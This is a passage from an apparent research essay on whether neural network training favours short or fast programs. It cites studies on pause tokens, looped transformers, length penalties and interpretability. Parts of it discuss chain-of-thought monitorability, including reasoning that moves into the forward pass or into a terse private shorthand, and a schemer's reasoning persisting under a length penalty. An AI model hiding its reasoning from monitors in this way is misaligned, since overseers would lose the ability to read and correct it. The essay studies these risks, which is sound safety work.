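This theorem shows that the weights exist, but training may not find them. It also implies an advantage for reasoning text over a single pass only if TC0 is smaller than P, which nobody has proved.

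Written steps also let a model reuse its weights. If the model writes down the state of the search after each step, one copy of the search procedure is enough, and the path-finder shrinks from 21,500 bits back to about 2,000.

However, the model can only pass information back to its first layer as text. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the model's internal representation of that token has 8,192 numbers. Recording which of a maze's 1,000 squares a search has reached can take 1,000 bits, which requires at least 59 tokens.

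### Pause tokens add width

Developers can also add tokens that carry no content, called pause or filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. The model does the usual computation for each one and can store intermediate results there. But because the dots are known in advance, the model can process them all at once, without waiting for the output of one before starting the next.

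The table shows what 1,000 extra tokens add when the 64-layer model starts from 1,024 tokens of text. The operation counts cover the extra tokens and the first token of the answer.

| Extra tokens | Total operations | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102 billion | 5,056 |
| 1,000 pause tokens | 103 trillion | 5,120 |
| 1,000 reasoning tokens | 103 trillion | 5.1 million |

A charge on total computation would treat the dots and the reasoning alike, but a charge on serial depth would hardly register the dots.

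London and Kanade proved that the extra width from pause tokens lets a transformer compute more functions. If the model stores each number with a fixed number of bits, it can compute only part of the class AC0 without pause tokens, but all of AC0 with polynomially many. If the precision may grow with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer with polynomially many pause tokens can compute exactly the class TC0. The construction assigns one pause token to every gate and every wire of a circuit. Two transformer layers then simulate one circuit layer. The first copies the gates' values onto the wires, and the second combines them at the next gates. A circuit with more layers still needs a deeper transformer.

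They also trained two-layer transformers to tell whether a string of 20 to 300 bits contains an odd number of ones. Without pause tokens, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. When they let every position read the whole string, instead of only what came before it, accuracy stayed near perfect up to about 200 bits, and pause tokens did better still. But no version beat guessing without training labels for intermediate results. For the pause tokens, these labels indicated whether the string had at least one 1, at least two, and so on. A model trained on ordinary text would not get this much help. London and Kanade think pause tokens have limited practical use.

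### Running the same layers many times

A looped or recurrent-depth transformer passes its activations through the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces a token, and it doesn't have to write any text between loops. If the block has depth D and runs r times, the serial depth is about r·D, but the weights take the same number of bits whatever r is.

In this respect, a looped transformer is closer to the setting of Levin complexity than a standard transformer, which needs new weights for every repeated step. But looping does not penalize running time. With a fixed number of loops, running time still has only a hard limit.

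Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. It has two layers that read the input, a block of four that repeats, and two that produce the output. With 32 loops, these eight layers give a depth of 2 + 4·32 + 2 = 132 layers. During training, they drew the number of loops at random for each sequence, usually moderate but occasionally very large, so that the model would work with any number of loops. To save memory, they adjusted the weights using only the last eight loops.

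The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on four multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score 25%. SciQ and ARC-Easy contain science questions, the task in HellaSwag is to pick the most likely continuation of a passage, and MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects.

| Loops | Effective layers | SciQ | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 47.1 | 34.9 | 29.3 | 23.6 |
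| 4 | 20 | 80.0 | 49.1 | 43.5 | 23.4 |
| 8 | 36 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 58.5 | 25.3 |
| 16 | 68 | 93.9 | 69.5 | 64.7 | 31.3 |
| 32 | 132 | 93.5 | 69.9 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Recall of science facts is close to its best after eight loops, while the MMLU score only starts to rise at sixteen. The last doubling adds almost nothing to any of the four scores, so even a small penalty per doubling would have stopped most of these computations at sixteen loops.

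Geiping and colleagues also trained a model with the same number of parameters but no loops, and compared the two after 180 billion tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the looped model solved 9.0% and the other 1.8%. They report that looping helps most on harder tasks, but the gains in their results don't consistently follow difficulty. Looping added 7.4 points on SciQ but only 2.2 on ARC-Challenge, the harder version of ARC-Easy. The comparison also holds description length equal but not computation, since training the looped model takes about as much computation per token as training a standard model with 32 billion parameters.

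They hoped that a model with few weights and a lot of computation would learn general problem-solving methods instead of memorising answers. Consistent with this, when they ran the model with a single loop, its scores on hard tasks barely changed between 180 billion and 800 billion tokens of training, so nearly all the later progress came from repeating the block. This doesn't show that the repeated steps are a general method, since they could be many small corrections to a guess.

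OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, may be a looped model. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that it uses recurrent depth. If so, it probably does not loop many times. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese article, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the computational depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That is small compared with the sixteenfold range in the table, but Redwood Research estimates that doubling the depth by looping equals years of growth in depth without it.

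### When the model chooses how long to run

A looped model can also decide for each token how many loops to use, and training can charge for them. Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, built models of this kind to see whether harder inputs get more loops. For each token, a small extra network outputs a probability distribution q over the number of loops d. The training loss is

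prediction loss + γ · KL(q ‖ p), with p(d) ∝ b^−d,

where KL measures how far q departs from p, a prior that the researchers chose. The prior divides the probability by b for every additional loop. Written out, and leaving aside a constant, the second term is

γ · (log b · E[d] − H(q)),

where E[d] is the expected number of loops and H(q) is the entropy of q, which rewards keeping several options open. So the charge is linear, with the same price for every loop.

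The choice of prior determines the form of the penalty. If p(d) were proportional to d^−w, the same calculation would give w·E[log d], the logarithmic penalty of Levin complexity and the speed priors. Before multiplying by γ, going from 7 loops to 14 adds seven bits to the penalty under the researchers' prior with b = 2, and one bit under the alternative with w = 1.

They trained the models on tasks whose difficulty they could set. On arithmetic problems with 3 to 16 operations, the models reached 94.3% accuracy with up to 14 loops. On a second task, the models had to identify which points in a network of up to 30 a given point depended on, and they reached 100% accuracy with at most six loops. The average number of loops rose with difficulty on both tasks, although the models had no labels showing which instances were hard.

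During training, the models first learned the task using nearly all the available loops, then reduced the number while keeping their accuracy. If larger networks behave similarly, a penalty on running time would mostly act late in training, by shortening the computation in a solution already found. It might then have less influence over which kind of solution training finds.

One version of the model chose the number of loops right after the first layers, and another decided after each loop whether to stop. In the network task, the first version's loop count mainly reflected how many connections a point had. The second version's loop count rose with how deep a standard search would have to go at that point, which suggests a search that runs until it is done.

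None of this produced general algorithms. Moosa and colleagues also trained models on 23 textbook problems, such as sorting, and left some input sizes out of the training data. Accuracy dropped sharply on the missing sizes, even those between sizes seen in training, although the models often ran more loops on larger inputs. A short program can sort any list, and the architecture favored such a program in description length, but training still settled on solutions tied to particular sizes.

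The allocation also stopped matching difficulty on problems in ordinary language. The researchers added the two stopping rules to an eight-loop version of the Llama model and tested it on school mathematics problems, some with one or two extra clauses.

| Model | Accuracy, standard problems | Loops | Accuracy, two extra clauses | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always eight loops | 46.3% | 8 | 5.8% | 8 |
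| Decides early | 45.7% | 6.1 | 5.8% | 6.0 |
| Decides after each loop | 43.7% | 4.1 | 5.1% | 4.0 |

Halving the number of loops lost 2.6 points on the standard problems, but the harder problems did not get more loops.

### A price on each token

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, a checker scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so developers may add a length penalty. The simplest objective is

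R − λT,

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, T is the number of tokens, and λ is the price of one token. Since each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, this is close to a linear charge on running time, and it applies afresh to every problem. A token budget is a hard limit instead: the answer earns nothing if the reasoning goes over. A logarithmic version, R − λ·log2 T, would charge for each doubling.

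Suppose a short line of reasoning solves a problem 60% of the time, and one sixteen times as long solves it 80% of the time. The short and long reasoning take 200 and 3,200 tokens on an easier problem, and 2,000 and 32,000 on a harder one. Each cell gives the average reward for the short reasoning, then for the long.

| Penalty | Easier problem | Harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50,000 per token | 0.60 / 0.74 | 0.56 / 0.16 |
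| 0.02 per doubling | 0.45 / 0.57 | 0.38 / 0.50 |
| Budget of 10,000 tokens | 0.60 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0 |

The linear penalty favours long reasoning on the easier problem and short reasoning on the harder one, although the extra text is equally useful on both. The logarithmic penalty favours long reasoning on both, because the difference in penalty depends only on the ratio between the lengths. A linear penalty suited to short problems is therefore too high for long ones, unless developers scale it to the problem.

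These objectives measure reward, while Levin complexity measures bits, and one common addition to the training makes it possible to convert between them. Developers often penalise the model for moving away from the probabilities π₀ that it gave to each text before reinforcement learning. If β is the strength of that penalty, the policy with the highest total gives a text y a probability proportional to

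π₀(y) · e^(R/β) · e^(−λT/β).

With β = 0.01 and a penalty of 1/50,000 per token, the last factor halves every 347 tokens. If the penalty is λ·log2 T instead, the last factor becomes T^−w, with w = λ/(β·ln 2). Two texts with equally good answers then have weights proportional to π₀(y)/T^w. At w = 1, this has the same form as the speed prior S_Kt, which weights a program by 2^−|p|/t. The starting model's probability, π₀(y), replaces 2^−|p|, and T replaces t. For β = 0.01, w = 1 corresponds to a penalty of about 0.007 per doubling of T.

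The likeness is limited because the formula ranks texts written by a model and does not apply directly to the weights of the network that writes them. It also describes the ideal end of training. Under the linear penalty above, an unnecessary passage of 50 tokens lowers the reward by 0.001. If 80% of the answers are right, detecting that difference amid random successes and failures would take over a million samples with the passage and as many without. Short unnecessary passages, including a schemer's extra reasoning, may therefore persist for a long time under a mild length penalty.

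### Where the missing steps go

A length penalty applies to the text a model writes but not to the computation inside each forward pass. The model can shorten its reasoning by leaving out repetition and needless checks, or by skipping steps it needs, which lowers accuracy. Both reliably shorten the whole computation. The model can also pack more into each token or carry out some steps inside the forward pass, but these don't reliably shorten the whole computation. If steps move inside the forward pass, the penalty changes where the model does the work and has little effect on which solution it uses.

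One could separate these cases by testing the model without reasoning text before and after training with the penalty. If accuracy without text goes up, the model probably now does some of the steps internally. If accuracy stays the same both without text and with the shorter text, the model has either dropped useless steps or written the useful ones more densely.

The published evidence is indirect. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, studied a model whose reasoning had become less informative to an outside reader after training compressed it. When they rewarded the model for reasoning text that carried information about its output, the text became more informative again. So compression can remove information as well as padding. But the experiment does not show whether the steps had moved into the forward pass or into a terse private shorthand, because a reader would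 lose information in either case.

Reasoning text may also get shorter without a penalty on length. According to 华尔街见闻, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka thinks stronger models write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less often. Raschka's example is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, in which Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance. This explanation is plausible for models of different strength. It does not rule out that stronger models also do some steps internally instead of writing them out, because a model that can do more in each pass would also make fewer written mistakes.

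### How much models can do without writing

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which includes measurements of what frontier models can do when they must answer without written reasoning. The difficulty of each mathematics problem is measured by the time strong competition students would need to solve it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take these students about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it had reached about 6 minutes.

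A separate test, reported in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, covers more kinds of task. It estimates that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time is probably 15 to 40 minutes, though it could be as short as 8 minutes or as long as an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the set. Using data up to April 2026, the same testers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra improved most clearly on tasks whose steps depend on one another, such as following a chain of references from one entry to the next, where limited depth should reduce performance most.

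OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reasoning without written steps improves with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity in the model before fine-tuning. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token; a value of 8 means it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity correlates strongly with better reasoning without written steps. Ordinary training on text, which lowers perplexity, therefore seems to increase what a model can do in a single pass, even with no penalty on the length of its reasoning.

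If Pachocki's figure is right, the number of sequential steps available per forward pass has at most doubled since GPT-4. Without writing out their reasoning, the models tested before Astra could solve problems that take a human 6 minutes, while Astra could solve problems that take 40. Minutes of human work are not steps of computation, so the two numbers need not grow together, but most of the gain probably came from better use of the available depth, with each step doing more or more steps running in parallel. If so, earlier models must have done much less than their depth allowed, like the small transformers that failed to find a known shallow circuit. A computation that is too long for one model's forward pass may therefore fit into a later model's, even if the limit on sequential steps stays the same.

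## What trained networks show about length, speed and search

More than one program can fit within a limit on sequential steps, so researchers have to examine trained networks to learn which one training finds.

An experiment could measure w, the exchange rate between length and running time. Researchers would train many networks on tasks with two known solutions, one D bits shorter and the other R doublings faster. They would vary D and R to find the point where training switches from one solution to the other, which is where D = w·R. No published study appears to have done this. Existing studies examine length, speed or internal mechanisms separately, so at most they make some values of w implausible.

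### Small weights and short programs

Most developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly after each training step. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves that in one kind of network, the smallest weights that can compute a function depend on the length of the shortest program for that function.

The networks are transformers that repeat a single block of layers for as long as they need. Their weights are all whole multiples of a fixed number δ. Let K be the Kolmogorov complexity of the function, and let n be the smallest possible total size of the weights, in units of δ. Then for large K,

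n ≈ K / log2 K,

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. For a function with a complexity of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000, or roughly 50,000 non-zero weights.

The proof converts networks into programs and vice versa. A program can describe a network with n non-zero weights by listing where those weights are. Each position takes about log2 n bits, so the program is about n·log2 n bits long. Conversely, the choice of where to put a weight can store about log2 n bits, so n weights can encode a program of about n·log2 n bits.

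The total counts each weight once, however many times the block runs, so a preference for small weights in these networks corresponds to w = 0. This correspondence depends on the loop. Musat cites a 2025 theorem by Jacot about residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input. The theorem relates a residual network's smallest possible weights to the size of the smallest circuit that approximates the function. Circuits have no loops, so the same preference penalises repeated steps in residual networks.

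Musat's theorem is too coarse to compare two possible goals. The proof leaves an error term proportional to n, which could be tens of thousands of bits in the example, while a schemer's simpler goal might take only 20 or 50 fewer bits to specify. The theorem is also about the smallest possible weights, and training may stop far from them.

Training sometimes moves a network towards a shorter program. In grokking, described in 2022, a network first memorises its training examples, and weight decay later leads it to a solution that also works on new ones. For addition on a clock with 97 hours, a full table has 9,409 entries and takes about 62,000 bits, while the rule fits in a line of code. With a difference that large, the table would score better only if w were enormous.

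### Simple functions in random networks

Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested the preference for simplicity more directly, in much smaller networks, in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023; published in Nature Communications in 2025). They studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or no. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a function's answers form a string of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 such functions (about 3 × 10^38).

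The researchers set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They estimated each function's complexity K with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which gives low scores to strings with repeated patterns. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost never come up twice. Instead, the probability of a function f fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, within the limit

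P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK + b),

where a and b are constants.

The strength of this bias matters because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows as about 2^K. If the probability of each one falls as 2^−K, every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If it falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the functions with complexity 100 are together 1,024 times as likely as those with complexity 50.

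Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias toward simple functions by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution. Even then, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average one. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes on them, then tested them on the other 64. The strongly biased networks usually found functions simpler than the target, while the weakly biased ones usually found more complex ones. On simple targets, the weakly biased networks made many more mistakes than the strongly biased ones. Both did badly on very complex targets.

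Most of this bias in trained networks seems to come from the starting distribution. An earlier study that Mingard and colleagues cite found that, to a first approximation, gradient descent arrives at each function as often as randomly sampling weights and keeping only the samples that fit the data.

This is good evidence that training favours functions with regular patterns of answers, but it gives little information about w. All the networks had ten layers, so every function took the same time to compute. Lempel-Ziv compression also detects only patterns that a fast program can reproduce. If a short but slow program produced 128 answers with no visible pattern, the function would score as complex. A preference for short programs would therefore look much the same as a preference for short, fast ones. A search program and a stored table would also get the same score if they gave the same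 answers.

Ebtekar and colleagues describe a related 2024 proof by Buzaglo and others that functions a narrow network could compute take up a disproportionately large share of a wide network's possible weight settings. A narrow network needs fewer operations and a shorter description, so if this bias is behind the results, it favours both of these, but it does not favour fewer layers. Ebtekar and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether the bias extends to all short programs, or what it implies for practical training methods.

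Sterkenburg objected in March 2026 to treating the Lempel-Ziv measure as a stand-in for a universal simplicity prior. Any probability distribution corresponds to some way of encoding data, with shorter codes for more likely items. Every learning method therefore has a "simplicity bias" by some measure, and the general theory gives no reason to prefer one measure over another. Sterkenburg thinks it is more useful to say that these networks have the same bias as one popular compression method, and then ask which kinds of data suit that bias.

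This is a strong objection to claims that neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction, but it does not undermine the measurements. Mingard and colleagues chose a standard compression method that has nothing to do with neural networks, and it could easily have failed to predict which functions the networks produce. The objection does matter for arguments about learned goals, because a goal that is short in English or Python may not be short by the measure that training favours. The experiments with seven inputs give no way to check whether it is.

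### Eight steps and 48 steps of the same rule

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* includes experiments in which the time needed to compute the answer does vary. They use one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life, in which each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Each cell is either on or off, so three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule takes only eight bits to write down.

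The researchers trained transformers to predict what a random row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, the models quickly learned to do this. Under rule 54, which produces moving shapes that collide, they improved slowly. Under rule 30, which produces apparently random patterns, they made no progress.

In another experiment with rule 30, the models had to predict only eight steps ahead, and they learned to do so as well as possible. The shortest program for eight steps is nearly the same as the one for 48, since only the number of steps changes. Going from eight steps to 48 doubles the running time 2.6 times, which adds 2.6 bits to the Levin complexity. Learning the rule would have saved the model up to one bit for every cell it predicted, or millions of bits over the whole dataset. A logarithmic penalty could therefore explain the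 failure at 48 steps only if w were in the millions.

A hard limit is a much more natural explanation. Nobody knows a shortcut for rule 30, and 48 steps may be too many for one forward pass. Or a solution may fit in one pass but training can't find it, as with the known shallow circuit in the experiments by He and colleagues. The two rule 30 experiments also differed in other ways, so they don't show exactly where the limit is.

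The researchers also compared two kinds of model on rule 54, one that predicted the final row directly and one that worked out the intermediate rows one after another. For each compute budget, they picked the model with the smallest sum of model length and encoded data length, the sum they use to define epiplexity. At small budgets the direct model was better, and its description grew as it learned more about the moving shapes. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step model suddenly did better, and the description length dropped sharply. The researchers think it had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly.

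This is the trade-off between length and time that the theory predicts, but it does not show what training favors, because the researchers, not gradient descent, chose the best model for each budget. The budget also includes training, not just running time. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, while running it on D tokens takes about 2ND, so with equal numbers of tokens, training takes three quarters of the total.

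The method for estimating description length is useful in its own right, because few others give a number of bits for a large network. Its simpler version adds up how much worse the network predicted each training item when it first saw it than the finished network would:

length ≈ Σ_i [ log2 1/p_i(z_i) − log2 1/p_final(z_i) ],

where p_i(z_i) is the probability that the network gave to item z_i before training on it. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per item to 3 over 1,000 items, the estimate is 1,000 bits. A more rigorous version usually gives a result several times smaller. Such estimates can rank datasets by how much a network learns from them, but they cannot detect a goal that is 50 bits shorter than another.

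The drop in description length for rule 54 is also unusual. For natural data such as text, the researchers expect models with more computation to learn longer programs, because better predictions make up for the extra length.

### How much of their depth networks use

If training favoured fast computation, networks might finish easy problems in their early layers and use the later ones only when necessary. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this pattern in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 language models.

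In their main test, Csordás and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on school mathematics problems. They repeated each run with one layer left out and measured how much the later layers' outputs changed. Layers in the first half affected much of what came after them. Layers in the second half affected the next token but had little effect on each other and almost none on later tokens. The researchers conclude that the second half mainly makes small corrections to the predicted probabilities.

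The models did not use more depth on harder problems. The average position of the layers that mattered, weighted by their importance, did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of facts a model had to combine to answer a question. In a sum with several operations, the later operations did not take place in later layers, which is where they would be if the model worked through the sum in order.

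They also took a shallower and a deeper Qwen model and trained linear maps to predict one model's internal state from the other's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. The deeper model seems to spread the same computation over more layers.

These findings are evidence against a penalty on running time within the limit. Under such a penalty, the deeper model should have finished early and left its last layers idle. Instead it used all its layers and took smaller steps. This fits an exchange rate of w = 0 below a hard limit. But the longest chain of useful steps seems to be much shorter than the number of layers allows, so the practical limit may be well below the serial depth.

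Csordás and colleagues used only ten problems for most of their measurements, and they mention contrary evidence. Deeper models do better on benchmarks overall. In earlier work, Gromov and colleagues could remove about half of a model's layers with little loss on general exam questions, but not on mathematics. The results may also not hold for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which seems to use its depth better.

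### Shallow paths in image networks

The idea that deep networks rely on short computations goes back to work on image recognition. In a residual network, a signal can pass through each block or skip it, so a network with 54 blocks contains 2^54 paths from input to output. Veit, Wilber and Belongie reported in 2016 that in a 110-layer network of this kind, most of the gradient, the signal used to adjust the weights during training, came from paths only 10 to 34 layers long. A typical path is longer, but the gradient shrinks rapidly with every block it passes through.

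This could produce a penalty on depth. If each extra block cut the gradient by a constant factor, the penalty would grow with each added step rather than with each doubling of the number of steps. But a weak gradient only slows learning, and nobody has shown how much it reduces the chance that training ends with a deep solution.

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, applied a related idea to individual features. A feature here is a direction in the network's internal state that corresponds to something in the image, such as grass or an animal's ear. The researchers extracted 10,000 features from the end of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and measured how early in the network a simple linear readout could detect each one. Their complexity score is

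1 − (1/n) · Σ_l I_l,

where n is the number of layers and I_l is the information about the feature that the readout finds in layer l. If we scale this information to run from 0 to 1, a feature that is fully readable from the second of ten layers onwards scores 0.1. One that becomes readable only in the last layer scores 0.9.

Colours and lines had low complexity scores, while ears and structured objects had high ones. The network learned simple features earlier in training, and its skip connections carried them almost directly to the end of the network. Complex features tended to have less influence on its decisions.

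The most relevant finding is that features important to the network's decisions became readable at earlier layers as training went on. A penalty on running time would produce this change, but so could training for accuracy alone, because all the later layers can build on a useful feature once an early layer computes it. Fel and colleagues mention Levin's measure as background, but their own score covers only depth and not the number of bits needed to specify a feature, so it cannot give a value for w.

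### Double descent and two meanings of speed

*Musings on the Speed Prior* uses a pattern called double descent to argue that selecting for speed makes networks generalise worse. *Deep Double Descent* (2019) describes the pattern in image recognition and translation. As researchers add parameters to a network, its error on new examples falls, then rises until the network is just large enough to fit the training set. With still more parameters, the error falls again.

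Hubinger argues that larger networks need more computation, so choosing the fastest network that fits the data would select one at the size where the error peaks. The essay also includes a reply, which is that the argument may hold for total computation but does not seem to hold for depth. Networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well, so developers could penalise depth heavily and still get good results.

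A commenter thought the original argument was wrong, because double descent experiments vary the width of the layers, and networks of the same depth take about the same time to run. The commenter is right if speed means serial depth. Doubling the width of the 64-layer model from earlier would quadruple its weights and operations, but would increase its serial depth only from 5,056 steps to 5,312, or about 5%.

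The argument has a problem even when speed means total operations, because the number of weights is a crude measure of both computation and description length. The network at the peak has the fewest weights of any that fit the training data, so the same evidence would also count against short descriptions. More likely, neither the number of weights nor the number of operations is a good measure of the program the network has learned.

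*Inductive biases stick around* takes this second view and argues that larger networks generalise better partly because what they learn is simpler. A larger network can run programs that need more computation, so training can select from more programs, and the shortest one available may be shorter. In the same way, time-bounded complexity can fall when the time limit rises. The sudden drop for rule 54 also fits this explanation, although the same researchers expect natural data to show the opposite trend. On either view, double descent is at most a reason for developers not to penalise total computation heavily, and it does not show how heavily ordinary training already penalises it.

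### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

Looking for search inside networks tests the 2019 hypothesis by Hubinger and colleagues more directly. The clearest examples of search come from games.

In 2025, Bush and colleagues studied a small recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network runs the same layers several times before each move and keeps its internal state between moves. The researchers could read that state to find the routes the network planned for the boxes, and when they edited those plans, its moves changed to match. The network seemed to extend its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. It solved more puzzles when the researchers gave it extra computation time.

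The chess program Leela has no such loop when it chooses a move in a single forward pass, without its usual tree search. Jenner and colleagues nevertheless reported in 2024 that the network represents future moves and that these representations affect its choice. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a simple readout identified the best move two turns ahead 92% of the time. This is evidence that the network looks ahead along one line, but not that it searches among alternatives. A 2025 follow-up by Cruz found signs that the network processes several lines and uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

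These findings fit the prediction that varied tasks favour search, and they make it unlikely that training penalises running time heavily enough to remove all search. They don't show that w is low, however. Looking ahead improves play, so training may keep it even if it carries a considerable penalty. Leela's look-ahead fits into one forward pass, so it may carry no penalty at all.

### Arithmetic rules and failed graph search

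Nikankin and colleagues found in 2024 that Llama 3 8B and several other language models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, each in a few neurons, rather than by following a general method or looking up memorised sums. One neuron might respond when the answer lies within a certain range, and another when the answer leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. No single rule determines the answer, but their combined effect usually produces the right one.

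This is hard to explain with any value of w. The schoolbook method for adding two three-digit numbers takes three column sums and a few carries, so it is short and shallow. A large collection of overlapping rules is probably longer and not much faster. If training minimised length plus w times the logarithm of running time, it should have found the schoolbook method. But the models learned arithmetic from ordinary text, where sums are rare and a rough rule already improves the predictions. Training can add such rules one at a time, but half of a carrying procedure may not improve the predictions.

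In another 2024 study, Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers to find a path between two points in a graph, and avoided a shortage of data by generating as many examples as they needed. The transformers did learn to search when the mixture of examples was carefully balanced. For each point, they stored the set of points reachable from it. Each layer combined these sets, so the distance covered could double from one layer to the next. This resembles the shallow maze circuit described earlier.

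As the networks of points grew larger, however, training failed more often. Adding parameters did not help, and neither did letting the models write out their steps.

| Network | Sequential steps available | Training data | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban player | Several loops per move, with memory between moves | A very large set of generated puzzles | Plans that guide its moves |
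| Leela, without tree search | One forward pass | A very large number of games | Look-ahead of several moves |
| Llama 3 8B, arithmetic | One forward pass of 32 layers | Ordinary text | Many simple rules |
| Small transformers, path-finding | One forward pass, or written steps | Unlimited generated examples | Search on small problems, failure on larger ones |

Running time does not easily explain the path-finding failures, because doubling the distance takes only one more layer. Program length doesn't easily explain them either, since each layer does the same kind of work. Gradient descent did not reach a solution that was short and fast enough. In cases like this, how easily training can build a program step by step seems to matter more than the program's length or running time, and no value of w accounts for that.
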